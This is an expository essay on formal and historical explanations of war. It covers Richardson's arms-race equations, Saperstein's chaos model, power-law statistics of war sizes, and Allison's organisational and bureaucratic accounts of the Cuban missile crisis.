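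In Vienna, at least, a change in who had influence did matter. Conrad had called for war against Serbia many times before 1914, and Franz Ferdinand, whose assassination set off the crisis, had been the most powerful man to oppose him.

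## Arms races described by equations without goals

Sir Edward Grey wrote after the First World War that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". He explained that if one side has arms, the other side must have them too. On this view, it hardly matters whether German leaders preferred a local war to a continental one, because the build-up would have led to war whatever they wanted.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and a Quaker, began to describe the causes of war with equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He published an early version in 1919, but his book *Arms and Insecurity* reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares the role of his two equations in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in economics.

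### Richardson's two equations

Let x and y be the levels of arms of two countries. Richardson's action–reaction model describes how fast each level changes:

dx/dt = a·y − m·x + g

dy/dt = b·x − n·y + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. It has three parts:

- a·y is the reaction to the rival. The more arms the rival has, the faster the country adds to its own, and a measures how strongly it reacts.
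- m·x is the burden of cost. Arms are expensive and tiring to maintain, so a large stock slows further growth.
- g is a standing grievance, which pushes the country to arm even if the rival has nothing. It is negative if the country is content.

The second equation has the same form, with b, n and h for the other country.

The two levels stop changing when a·y + g = m·x and b·x + h = n·y. Solving these together gives the equilibrium:

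x* = (n·g + a·h) / (m·n − a·b)

y* = (m·h + b·g) / (m·n − a·b)

Whether the countries get there depends on how strongly they react compared with how much the cost holds them back. Suppose the first country acquires one extra unit of arms and keeps it. The second country eventually adds b/n units in response, which gives the first a reason to add a/m times that amount, or ab/mn units. If ab/mn is less than one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the process dies out, but if it is more than one, each round is larger.

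The exact derivation leads to the same condition. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from equilibrium. The grievances cancel out, which leaves dX/dt = aY − mX and dY/dt = bX − nY. The solutions combine terms of the form e^(λt), where λ satisfies

λ² + (m + n)λ + (mn − ab) = 0

This equation always has two real roots, which add up to −(m + n) and multiply to mn − ab. If mn is greater than ab, both roots are negative and every disturbance fades. If mn is less than ab, one root is positive and the distance from equilibrium grows exponentially.

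Suppose two identical countries have a = b = 1, m = n = 2 and g = h = 3. The equilibrium is stable because mn = 4 is greater than ab = 1, and both sides settle at (2·3 + 1·3)/(4 − 1) = 3. If they start with no arms, each has about 1.9 after one year, 2.6 after two and 2.9 after three.

If the coefficients are swapped, so that a = b = 2 and m = n = 1, and the grievances stay at 3, the equilibrium is at −3 and the countries move away from it. Starting again from zero, each country's spending reaches about 5 after one year, 19 after two and 57 after three, and it keeps growing without limit.

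No one in either example has goals, because the equations contain no ranking of outcomes, no beliefs and no choice. Richardson (1951) explained in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* that the countries are unnamed because the motives are supposed to be "common to mankind". Elsewhere he called the equations a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

Even two contented countries can have an arms race. If a = b = 2 and m = n = 1 as before, but both grievances are −3, the equilibrium moves to +3 and remains unstable. If both countries start with 4 units of arms, they pass 20 within three years, and if both start with 2, they disarm. Their attitudes are the same in both cases, and only their initial arms differ. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions,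 g or h, is really defensiveness, a or b. The equations describe this security dilemma without modeling any decisions.

Some governments do have aggressive intentions, though. Richardson invented a defence minister of "Jedesland", German for "every country", who justifies his arms budget by the threat from others. Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection* cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark that Hitler talked like this minister in the 1930s while his behaviour signalled the opposite. Anyone who had treated German rearmament as a reaction to British and French arms would have expected British and French restraint to slow it.

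An equation without goals can describe governments that calculate carefully as well as governments that do not think at all, so it does not prove that a country has no goals. Before 1914 the British government aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. This was a deliberate policy with an obvious purpose, but Richardson's equations would represent it as a reaction coefficient. In 1975 the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the optimal strategies of two countries preparing for nuclear war.

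### A straight line through four points

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of the two European alliances before the First World War, in millions of pounds:

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |

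Budgets alone gave an incomplete measure of hostility, because the two alliances also traded with each other. In Richardson (1938), *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, he therefore redefined x as "threats minus co-operation". He also assumed that the alliances were alike, with a = b and m = n, and that trade was constant. Adding the two equations then gives a simple rule for total spending z:

dz/dt = (a − m)·(z − z₀)

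Here z₀ is the amount of spending that trade and goodwill just offset. If the rule is right, plotting each year's increase against that year's average total should give a straight line. The four increases, in millions of pounds, are 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3, and they lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. The line reaches zero growth at about £194 million. The excess over that level should roughly double every year, and it did. Starting from the total for 1909, the rule gives £216 million for 1911, £240 million for 1912 and £290 million for 1913, all within £2 million of the actual figures.

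Richardson could hardly believe how good the fit was. He thought it showed that foreign politics at the time had "a rather machine-like quality". Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces the passage. He also pointed out that spending in 1909 was only £5 million above the level that goodwill would have covered.

The model fits much less well when the alliances are considered separately. Under Richardson's assumptions, the gap between their budgets should move towards a fixed level in ever smaller steps. Instead, it grew by £2.6 million, then £6.7 million, then £10.6 million. It then shrank by £6.9 million because Germany raised its budget by £27 million in a single year. The straight line appears only because Richardson added two series that do not follow the model individually. Different coefficients for each alliance might fit better, but with five years of data almost any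 set of six coefficients could be made to look good.

Smith calls a more general problem one of identification. Spending can also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry and armed forces push for more every year, regardless of what the rival does. You can't tell from a plot of total spending whether this is happening or the countries are reacting to each other. An article in Military Strategy Magazine objects to accounts that give the pre-war arms race more "agency" than the people involved, and instead attributes the race to the strategies of the great powers.

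The model also contains no decision to fight. Richardson suggested that unlimited growth in arms could lead to war, but Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy. Richardson found that historians mention an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Even if his equations described the budgets of 1913 exactly, they would not explain why the July crisis ended in war when earlier crises had not.

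### Did the superpowers react to each other?

The Cold War provided a longer series of budgets and two states that each claimed to be responding to the other. In *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) used declassified American intelligence estimates of what each superpower spent on offensive strategic nuclear weapons between 1952 and 1976. They asked how well one could predict each country's spending from its own spending the year before and from its rival's spending.

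An extra dollar of American spending in one year went with 64 cents more American spending in the next, while an extra dollar of Soviet spending went with 35 cents less. For Soviet spending, an extra dollar of the country's own spending went with 93 cents more the next year, and an extra American dollar went with 6 cents less. Both estimated effects of the rival's spending were negative, whereas an arms race would make them positive, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual level. Allowing for delays of up to five years did not help.

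Kugler and colleagues concluded that there was no nuclear arms race. They inferred from this that the superpowers were not deterring each other. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh the attacker's gain. The inference is hard to accept, because a government can fear retaliation without changing its budget every time its rival does, especially if it already has enough weapons to retaliate.

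The figures from Kugler and colleagues could also reflect a strong Soviet reaction to an early American buildup. Offensive nuclear weapons fell from 18 per cent of the American defence budget in 1956–60 to 7 per cent in 1971–75, while the Soviet share rose from 7 to 13 per cent. The shares would move in opposite directions if the Americans built a large arsenal early and the Soviets spent fifteen years catching up. Kugler and colleagues admit that an early American lead could hide a reaction, but they doubt that bitter enemies would have let such a lead shrink.

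Some other studies had also found weak reactions. Kugler and colleagues report that Charles Ostrom tested a reaction model and a model of internal budget growth on total American and Soviet defence spending, and neither did better than a random model. John Lambert, however, found a reaction in strategic weapons that was strongest over two years. Rattinger's *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy* (1975) studied the European members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and found that bureaucratic momentum mattered far more than the other side's spending or international tension. His method favoured this result somewhat, because he first worked out how much each budget would grow from momentum alone and only then looked for reactions in what was left. Growth that both could explain therefore counted as momentum.

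Smith concludes that evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type is limited. India and Pakistan were among the better cases. Their spending between 1962 and 1997 seemed to fit such equations, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries openly became nuclear powers.

If budgets mostly follow last year's budget, that is evidence against the action–reaction model. It is also evidence against the unitary-actor model, because a state that chose its arms to achieve a national goal should change them when the threat changes. The evidence fits better with many actors, each defending its own programme. Kugler and colleagues suggest that American presidents and Soviet leaders wanted arms control agreements because these helped them resist their own subordinates' demands for money, which gave the leaders of the two countries a shared interest against those subordinates.

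The statistics can give this account only limited support, because momentum may begin as a reaction. Once a government has decided to build a missile force because of its rival, the programme can continue for ten years without further prompting from the rival. The annual figures would then show momentum in every year but the first.

### When chaos stands for war

Richardson's equations are linear, so they can only settle down or run away. They cannot show chaos, with its sensitivity to tiny differences at the start. Alvin Saperstein, an American physicist, proposed a model that can, in *Chaos: a model for the outbreak of war*, published in *Nature* in 1984. In his model x and y are the shares of national output that two countries spend on arms, and each year's share depends on the rival's share the year before:

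x(t+1) = 4a · y(t) · [1 − y(t)]

y(t+1) = 4b · x(t) · [1 − x(t)]

The coefficients a and b lie between 0 and 1. When the rival spends little, a country raises its own spending as the rival's rises, much as in Richardson's model. But the country's spending peaks when the rival spends half its output and falls if the rival spends more, which makes chaos possible.

The simplest case has identical countries that start with equal shares, so that both equations reduce to x(t+1) = 4a · x(t) · [1 − x(t)]. Biologists use the same equation, the logistic map, for animal populations. Its behaviour depends on a:

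- Below 0.25, spending falls to zero.
- Between 0.25 and 0.75, it settles at a constant share.
- Above 0.75, it alternates between a high and a low value, then among four values, then eight, and so on.
- Above about 0.89, it becomes chaotic, apart from some narrow ranges where regular cycles return.

With a = 1, if both countries start by spending 30.0 per cent of output, the model predicts they will spend 45 per cent after eight years. If they start at 30.1 per cent, it predicts 72 per cent. Nobody can measure a military budget accurately enough to predict which outcome will follow.

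Saperstein interprets the onset of chaos as the outbreak of war. As the Los Angeles Times' *Can You Calculate the Unpredictable?* explained in 1985, he saw war as a breakdown of predictability, like cigarette smoke that rises smoothly and then starts to swirl. In a chaotic system, a faulty radar or a disobedient officer could have enormous consequences. This is a poor definition of war, though it is a reasonable account of why some crises are dangerous. Germany planned its 1939 attack on Poland for months, and many people predicted it. An arms budget can also fluctuate unpredictably for years without leading to war.

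Saperstein applied the model to the arms spending of European countries in the 1930s. Each pair of successive years gives an estimate of a coefficient, since 4a = x(t+1) / (y(t) · [1 − y(t)]). This estimate is very sensitive to errors in the data. If a country spends 4 per cent of its output the year after its rival appeared to spend 1.5 per cent, a is about 0.68, which is well within the stable range when both countries have the same coefficient. If the rival really spent 1.1 per cent, a is about 0.92, which is in the chaotic range. Figures for the 1930s are not nearly accurate enough to exclude such errors, since governments hid some of their rearmament and definitions of military spending differed.

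A few annual figures can't show chaos directly. Distinguishing chaos from random shocks requires measuring how quickly paths from similar starting points separate, which takes a long series with little noise. With so few observations, the chaos comes from the equation the analyst chose.

The equation is doubtful at the edge of chaos, where it matters most, because the two identical countries would have to spend between about a third and nine tenths of their output on arms. No European country spent that much in peacetime in the 1930s. One could instead measure spending as a share of a lower maximum, but the choice of maximum would then largely determine whether the data looked chaotic.

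Saperstein (1991) later used the same approach in *The "Long Peace"* to examine the common claim that the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because there were only two of them. He found that a three-sided system becomes chaotic over a wider range of coefficients than a two-sided one.

In Richardson's model, three countries can be unstable together even if any two of them would be stable alone. Suppose each country reacts to every other with strength 1 and has a burden coefficient of 1.5. With two countries, spending stabilizes because 1.5² is greater than 1². With three, each country reacts to two rivals, so the combined reaction of 2 exceeds the burden of 1.5 and spending grows without limit.

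But this assumes that a country reacts to a second rival as strongly as to the first. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that more great powers make the world calmer because each has to divide its attention. If each country in the example splits its reaction, with strength 0.5 towards each rival, three countries are exactly as stable as two. So the mathematics alone can't settle the old argument about two-sided and three-sided worlds, because the answer depends on how much governments reduce their response to one rival when another appears.

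Saperstein was modest about what such models could predict, and in *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security* he asks whether prediction is meaningful at all in a given situation. He also came to think that models needed to include more than weapons. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"* (Saperstein, 1994) adds a variable for how friendly or hostile two nations are. He calls it intent, but it is closer to a mood than to a goal, since it doesn't represent what either nation would do with a victory.

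### Old enemies

A different kind of explanation starts from the past disputes between a pair of states. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), the political scientists Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz define an enduring rivalry as a pair of states with at least six militarised disputes over at least twenty years. A dispute is militarised if a government threatens, displays or uses force. Only a small minority of the pairs that ever had such a dispute qualify as enduring rivals, but those rivals fought about half of all wars between states since 1816.

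A history of disputes between two countries helps forecast where the next war will start, but it's weaker evidence that hostility causes war. Suppose every dispute has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a war, whatever happened before. A pair of countries with one dispute has a 5 per cent chance of fighting a war, while a pair with six has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. The second pair is more likely to fight only because it has had more disputes. To show that past disputes make the next one more dangerous, a study would have to find a higher risk per dispute among rivals than among other pairs with the same stakes and balance of power.

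The obvious alternative explanation is what is at stake. Two governments that want the same province will quarrel over it repeatedly and may eventually fight. The rivalry would then result from what each wants. Diehl and Goertz found that most rivalries settle early at a fairly steady level of severity rather than gradually escalating. A lasting dispute seems to explain this more easily than accumulating hatred does.

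Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), in *A critique of dyadic design*, argue that research treating pairs of states as separate cases wrongly assumes that events are independent and handles wars with many participants incoherently. *Dyadic clustering in international relations* uses the Second World War as an example. If pairs were independent, Germany's war with Poland would have nothing to do with its war with Britain, but Britain declared war because Germany had attacked Poland.

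The First World War shows how much counting each pair of states separately can distort the statistics. By the middle of August 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary were both at war with Serbia, Russia, France and Britain, so a dataset of pairs can record eight wars from one crisis. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent cases. If the eight wars were a single event, an analyst who counted them separately would report an uncertainty nearly three times too small. The dataset would also list Britain and Austria-Hungary as a pair that went to war, although they had hardly any quarrel of their own and studying their bilateral relations could not explain why they fought.

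Diehl and Thorin Wright replied in *A conditional defense of the dyadic approach* (2016) that every choice of unit simplifies, and that for some questions a pair is the right simplification. That seems correct for India and Pakistan, which have fought their wars mostly with each other. It is much less plausible where alliances spread a dispute to other states, or where dozens of armed groups fight at once, as in the Congo, which researchers have studied with network models instead. The objections of Cranmer and Desmarais also apply to unitary-actor models that consider only two states. The German government's choice in July 1914 depended on what it expected from Russia and Britain, so a model of Germany and Serbia alone could not explain it.

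### What the sizes of wars can tell us

Richardson also collected statistics on wars, and these have held up better than his model of arms races. He found that the number of wars beginning each year follows a Poisson distribution, as independent events do when they happen at a constant average rate. The sizes of wars, he found, have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous wars are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

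Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, give recent figures for 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed more than 16.6 million. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability that a war reaches size x follows a power law:

P(size ≥ x) = (x / 7061)^(−0.53)

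A war ten times as large is therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. The formula predicts that about one in sixty wars above the threshold should be as large as the Second World War. The data include about fifty wars above the threshold, so we would expect roughly one of that size, and the Second World War need not be an exception to the general pattern.

Aaron Clauset, the computer scientist who led this study, had used the same kind of data in 2018 to question whether the period since 1945 has been unusually peaceful. He concluded that the absence of very large wars would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was statistically clear that the risk had fallen. There have been too few large wars to tell whether nuclear weapons, trade or democracy have made a difference.

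In *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003), the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman offers one possible explanation for this pattern, using a computer model of artificial states on a grid. Each state attacks a neighbour when it is strong enough to expect to win. Conquerors grow, new technology lets them project power further, and fighting in one place makes nearby states more likely to fight. The sizes of the resulting wars follow a power law much like that of real wars. Cederman compares the system to a sandpile, where adding a grain usually does nothing but sometimes starts an avalanche.

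The 2025 study by Clauset, Cederman and colleagues leaves out motives altogether. It describes a war by its deaths in the first year and a series of escalation factors, each the ratio of one year's deaths to the previous year's. In data on civil wars since 1946, deaths were about as likely to rise by a given factor as to fall by it. In any additional year of a war, there was about a 10 per cent chance that deaths would at least double and a 1 per cent chance that they would increase tenfold or more.

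Because the factors multiply, wars that begin alike can turn out very differently. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and the yearly toll doubles in each of the next five years, the total is 63,000. If the yearly toll halves each year instead, the total is just under 2,000.

Clauset and colleagues simulate a civil war by drawing its length, first-year deaths and escalation factors at random from the historical record. The model has no adjustable parameters, but its simulated wars closely match the sizes of real ones. Very violent civil wars tend to calm down, and this matters for the match. Without the escalation factors, the model produces too few wars of intermediate size.

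The evidence on wars between states is weaker. The yearly data contain only 22 of them, so Clauset and colleagues used the escalation factors from civil wars. They dropped the tendency of large wars to de-escalate, multiplied the starting size by 20 and, in the version that fitted best, doubled the speed of escalation. The result resembles the record since 1823, but the match is weaker evidence because they tried several versions against that record. It shows only that escalation of this kind could produce wars as large as the world wars.

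In Cederman's model, states attack when they expect to gain, while the model by Clauset and colleagues has no actors, yet both produce heavy tails. So we can't infer from a heavy tail whether the people who started a war had aims, or whether those aims belonged to a state or a faction. We can't infer this from Richardson's Poisson distribution either, because telephone calls arrive at an exchange in much the same random pattern even though everyone who calls does so on purpose. Cioffi-Revilla (1989) argues more generally that viewing war as random does not rule out a rational explanation for it.

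An escalation factor also summarizes decisions. Deaths may double because a government calls up more men, an ally joins in or a commander orders an offensive. Clauset and colleagues think commitment problems may explain why wars escalate as often as they do. A commitment problem arises when one side cannot bind itself to keep a deal once its power has grown, so the other prefers to go on fighting. Wars do not, on average, calm down over time, as they should if the main effect of fighting were to show the two sides which was stronger. The commitment explanation depends on what the two sides want and believe, which the simulation leaves out.

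The statistics are evidence against the common inference that an enormous war must have had an enormous aim. If escalation works roughly as Clauset and colleagues describe, two governments could each start a war with the same goal, and one war could kill a thousand times as many people as the other.

They also create a difficulty for the unitary-actor model, which requires a value for "war" to predict whether a state will choose it. Under the fitted power law, the average size of a war depends mostly on the largest war one considers possible. The average for wars above the threshold is about 300,000 battle deaths if no war can be larger than the Second World War, and about 900,000 if a war ten times larger is possible. Even a government with clear goals may therefore have no reliable way to calculate the losses to expect from a war.

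## The Cuban missile crisis: one decision-maker or many organisations

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, whose revolutionary leader, Fidel Castro, had become his ally. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later. He debated in secret for six days with a group of advisers called ExCom, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of Cuba and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles.

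On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade the island. The next day he publicly added a second condition, that the Americans withdraw their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The same day, a Soviet battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American warships forced a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo to surface. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would return the missiles in Cuba to the Soviet Union.

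### One chess player or several

The political scientist Graham Allison used the crisis to challenge the unitary-actor model. His paper *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) explained the blockade in three ways. He extended the argument to the Soviet decisions in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book he revised with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999.

Model I, the rational actor model, is the same as the unitary-actor model. The analyst looks at what a state did and tries to find a goal that the action would have served best. The relevant facts are strategic, such as how many missiles each side had and what each had threatened. The model predicts that the more a state stands to lose from an action, the less likely it is to choose it.

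In Model II, large organisations produce a government's behaviour by following their standard procedures. Leaders can choose only among actions that some organisation has already rehearsed, and they know only what the organisations tell them. An analyst therefore studies manuals, budgets and training, and predicts that a government will do tomorrow roughly what it is doing today.

Model III treats a state's decision as the result of bargaining among officials. Each has a job and a reputation to protect and his own idea of the national interest, and the result may be one that none of them would have chosen. The analyst needs to know who was in the room and whom the president trusted. The model's best-known prediction is that "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's post is a good guide to his opinions.

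Allison compares the three models to explanations of a chess game in which an observer sees only the moves. At first she will assume that one player is trying to win. After several games she may suspect that separate organisations are moving their own pieces by fixed routines, or that several players with different aims are bargaining over every move.

Allison said his three accounts of the blockade were meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. Those hypotheses are easier to test now that historians have Kennedy's secret recordings of the ExCom meetings and many Soviet documents.

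### Why Khrushchev sent the missiles

The most common Model I answer in the 1960s was that Khrushchev wanted to reduce the large American lead in long-range nuclear weapons. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush of RAND, an American research institute, argued that he could not have wanted only to protect Cuba. A few medium-range missiles would have been enough for that, yet he also planned to send intermediate-range missiles, which cost more and were easier to spot.

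But Khrushchev also sent about 40,000 soldiers with short-range nuclear weapons, which could destroy an invading army but could not reach American cities. Horelick and Rush did not know about these weapons, and the missile gap does not explain them. Khrushchev had good reason to expect an invasion, since the Americans had backed a failed one at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), conclude that he wanted both to defend Cuba and to narrow the missile gap. Model I allows for two goals, but an analyst who looks for the single goal that best fits the action will tend to miss one.

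Model II explains a strange inconsistency in the deployment. The Soviet government carefully hid the missiles at sea, but left the launch sites in the open, laid out much like sites in the Soviet Union. A single decision-maker who cared that much about secrecy would be unlikely to do this. In the book, Allison attributes the exposed sites to the habits of the rocket forces, which had not needed to camouflage their sites at home. Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok give a similar account in *Blundering on the Brink* (2023), based on newly released Soviet military documents. The commander of the rocket forces, Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, had visited Cuba and wrongly reported that palm trees would hide the missiles.

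Model III explains the Soviet decision to send the missiles much less well. Khrushchev proposed the plan in May, and the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, approved it within days. His colleague Anastas Mikoyan objected, but Khrushchev did not have to make concessions to win his support. Mikoyan's objection suggests that another Soviet leader might not have sent the missiles, so it is safer to attribute the goal to Khrushchev than to the Soviet state.

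### Why Kennedy chose a blockade

ExCom considered six responses: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missiles, and a blockade. According to the Model I account, the blockade was the best of these. Castro did not control the missiles, and an invasion or a strike would kill Soviet soldiers and invite an attack on Berlin. A blockade showed resolve but left Khrushchev the choice of whether to fight. If he fought, the first battle would be in the Caribbean, where the American navy was much stronger. The argument's weakness is that a blockade could not remove missiles already in Cuba.

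Model II starts from the fact that most members of ExCom, including Kennedy, at first preferred an air strike, which they imagined as a "surgical" attack on the missiles alone. The Air Force instead adapted an existing plan for a large attack on Cuba. This plan required at least 500 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against airfields, storage depots and artillery as well as missiles. American manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, so planners assumed they might be moved before the bombs fell. In fact, moving one took six days. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney told Kennedy that a surgical strike could be at most 90 per cent effective. Allison says this estimate was false and effectively ruled out the strike.

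It is not clear that a better estimate would have changed much. Suppose that 90 per cent meant that each launcher had a nine in ten chance of being hit, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 24 medium-range launchers would then be:

0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers, the Air Force would have needed about a 99.6 per cent chance of hitting each one. Even then, some might have survived because the photographers had missed them. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) points out that Kennedy had learned at the Bay of Pigs to distrust military optimism, and could keep the air strike in reserve in case the blockade failed.

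Allison also argues that organisations determined when Kennedy learned of the missiles. On 4 October the committee in charge of U-2 flights decided to photograph western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force quarrelled over whose pilot should fly. Krasner attributes only five of the ten days to the quarrel and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. Before 4 October, the committee had avoided western Cuba because new anti-aircraft missiles there might bring down a plane and embarrass the president, a concern that went beyond the narrow interests of the CIA or the Air Force.

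In the Model III account, Kennedy could not ignore the missiles because he had publicly promised to act if the Soviet Union put offensive weapons in Cuba, and congressional elections were three weeks away. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, first argued that "a missile is a missile" wherever it was based, but switched to the blockade when he saw that Kennedy wanted a strong response. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, compared an air strike to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and adviser, also supported the blockade. Kennedy trusted these three men most, while the advocates of a strike included the military chiefs and the CIA director, John McCone.

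The recordings weaken part of this story. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory* (2012), the historian Sheldon Stern shows that Robert Kennedy was often among the hawks. On the first day he asked whether the United States could stage an incident as a pretext for invading Cuba. Allison relied on memoirs and interviews, and the participants had reason to remember themselves as prudent.

Krasner also shows that the positions people took in ExCom did not depend much on the offices they held. The military chiefs wanted to use force, as the model predicts, but their civilian superior McNamara argued against it. Dean Acheson, who favoured a strike, was a former secretary of state with no department to defend. Robert Kennedy ran the Justice Department, which had nothing to gain from either policy. They were all there because the president had invited them. Krasner's main objection to Model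 III is that the other players are not independent of the president, who appoints them, decides who has access to him and can dismiss them.

Krasner thinks the most important decision was the initial one to reject diplomacy and inaction, which only Kennedy could make. Kennedy knew that the missiles hardly changed the strategic balance, so understanding why he risked nuclear war over them requires looking at his values. The question also matters politically, because if the bureaucracy makes policy, voters can't sensibly punish a president for it.

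Krasner's argument about the choice of the blockade is stronger than Allison's. Organisations and advisers affected the options that reached Kennedy, but there is little evidence that he was pushed into a policy he did not want. However, Krasner concedes that Allison is more convincing about what happened after the decision.

### Events that no leader ordered

Allison's main example is a dispute between Kennedy and the navy. Kennedy wanted to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison used the place where a destroyer crew boarded the first ship to calculate that the navy had not moved the line. When McNamara asked the head of the navy, Admiral George Anderson, what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to cooperate, Anderson waved a copy of the navy's regulations at him.

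The confrontation at sea was less dangerous than either man thought. The journalist Michael Dobbs plotted the ships' positions for *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) and found that Khrushchev had turned the missile-carrying ships around on 23 October, before the blockade took effect. The events of 27 October are better evidence that leaders had lost control.

On the morning of 27 October 1962, Major Rudolf Anderson flew a U-2 over eastern Cuba. Soviet air defence officers feared that his photographs would guide an American attack, and they could not reach their commander, General Issa Pliyev. Two of his deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, gave the order to fire, and a missile killed Anderson. Moscow had approved the use of air defences against an American attack, but not against a single unarmed spy plane. The Soviet defence minister later told the officers that they had acted too hastily.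 Khrushchev seems to have misunderstood what happened, because he wrote to Castro the next day as if the Cubans had fired the missile.

In Washington, ExCom interpreted the shot as a deliberate escalation by Moscow. Its members had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would bomb an anti-aircraft site if it shot down a U-2. As Krasner notes, Kennedy overruled them and waited. If he had treated the Soviet Union as a single decision-maker, he would have retaliated for a decision that Khrushchev had not made.

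Captain Charles Maultsby was flying another U-2 that day, from Alaska towards the North Pole, to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he flew over the Chukotka peninsula in the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters went up to escort him home. Because of the alert that began on 22 October, the American planes carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and only the pilots' discipline prevented them from firing one. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet officers could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber. The day before the flight, the Air Force had launched a long-range missile from California on a scheduled test, as Scott Sagan reports in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

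The story of the submarine B-59 is harder to establish. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down and decided to surface after talking to two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. Orlov does not describe a formal vote, though many later retellings include one that Arkhipov won.

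Other officers from the same group of submarines doubted that Savitsky came so close to using the torpedo. In a 1997 account, Arkhipov said the danger was greatest after the submarine had surfaced, when American planes flew low and fired near it and a captain could have thought he was under attack. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya, in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005), found that the captains also disagreed about when their orders allowed them to use the weapon. It is well established that a nuclear-armed submarine was out of contact with Moscow while American ships harassed it, but much less certain that one man prevented a nuclear war.

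### The letters and the Jupiters

ExCom had to decide how to answer two offers from Khrushchev with different demands. Some members guessed that Kremlin hardliners had overruled him between the two letters. This Model III explanation was wrong. According to Fursenko and Naftali, Khrushchev was behind both offers. By 27 October he had come to think that an American attack was less likely and that he could ask for more. This fits easily into the unitary-actor model, since only his beliefs had changed.

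Kennedy thought most people would consider the exchange of missiles "a very fair trade". He accepted Khrushchev's first offer publicly, and that evening sent his brother to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, but that the Soviet government must keep this secret. The president told only a handful of advisers about the deal. He did not tell the Turks, or the vice-president and the CIA director, who both sat in ExCom. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963. In 1989 Sorensen admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis to conceal the deal.

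Two men with authority over their governments made a bargain, and their organisations carried it out over the following months. Few events in the history of foreign policy fit the unitary-actor model so well. Yet Allison's Model I account from 1969 persuasively explains why the United States did not trade the Jupiters, which is awkward for the model because Kennedy secretly agreed to trade them. On this account, an offer would have tempted Khrushchev to demand more and made European allies doubt American promises, so the middle of the crisis "was no time for concessions". These were reasonable arguments against a public trade, and they help explain the secrecy. But Allison himself warns that an imaginative analyst can always find some rationale for a government's choice.

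The loss of control on 27 October also gave both leaders a reason to settle quickly. Suppose a leader can concede today or hold out for one more day. With probability y the other side gives in first, which saves him the cost c of conceding. With probability h the day brings a war that nobody ordered, which costs him W more than conceding would have. Otherwise he faces the same choice tomorrow. Waiting is worthwhile only if:

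y · c > h · W

With invented values of 10 for c, 1,000 for W and 0.2 for y, a leader should wait only while the daily risk of an accidental war is below 0.2 per cent. If he puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, he will hold out. If he then learns that his own officers have shot down a plane without permission and raises his estimate to 1 per cent, he will concede, although neither his goals nor his view of the other side has changed. The economist Thomas Schelling called the deliberate use of this kind of danger a "threat that leaves something to chance".

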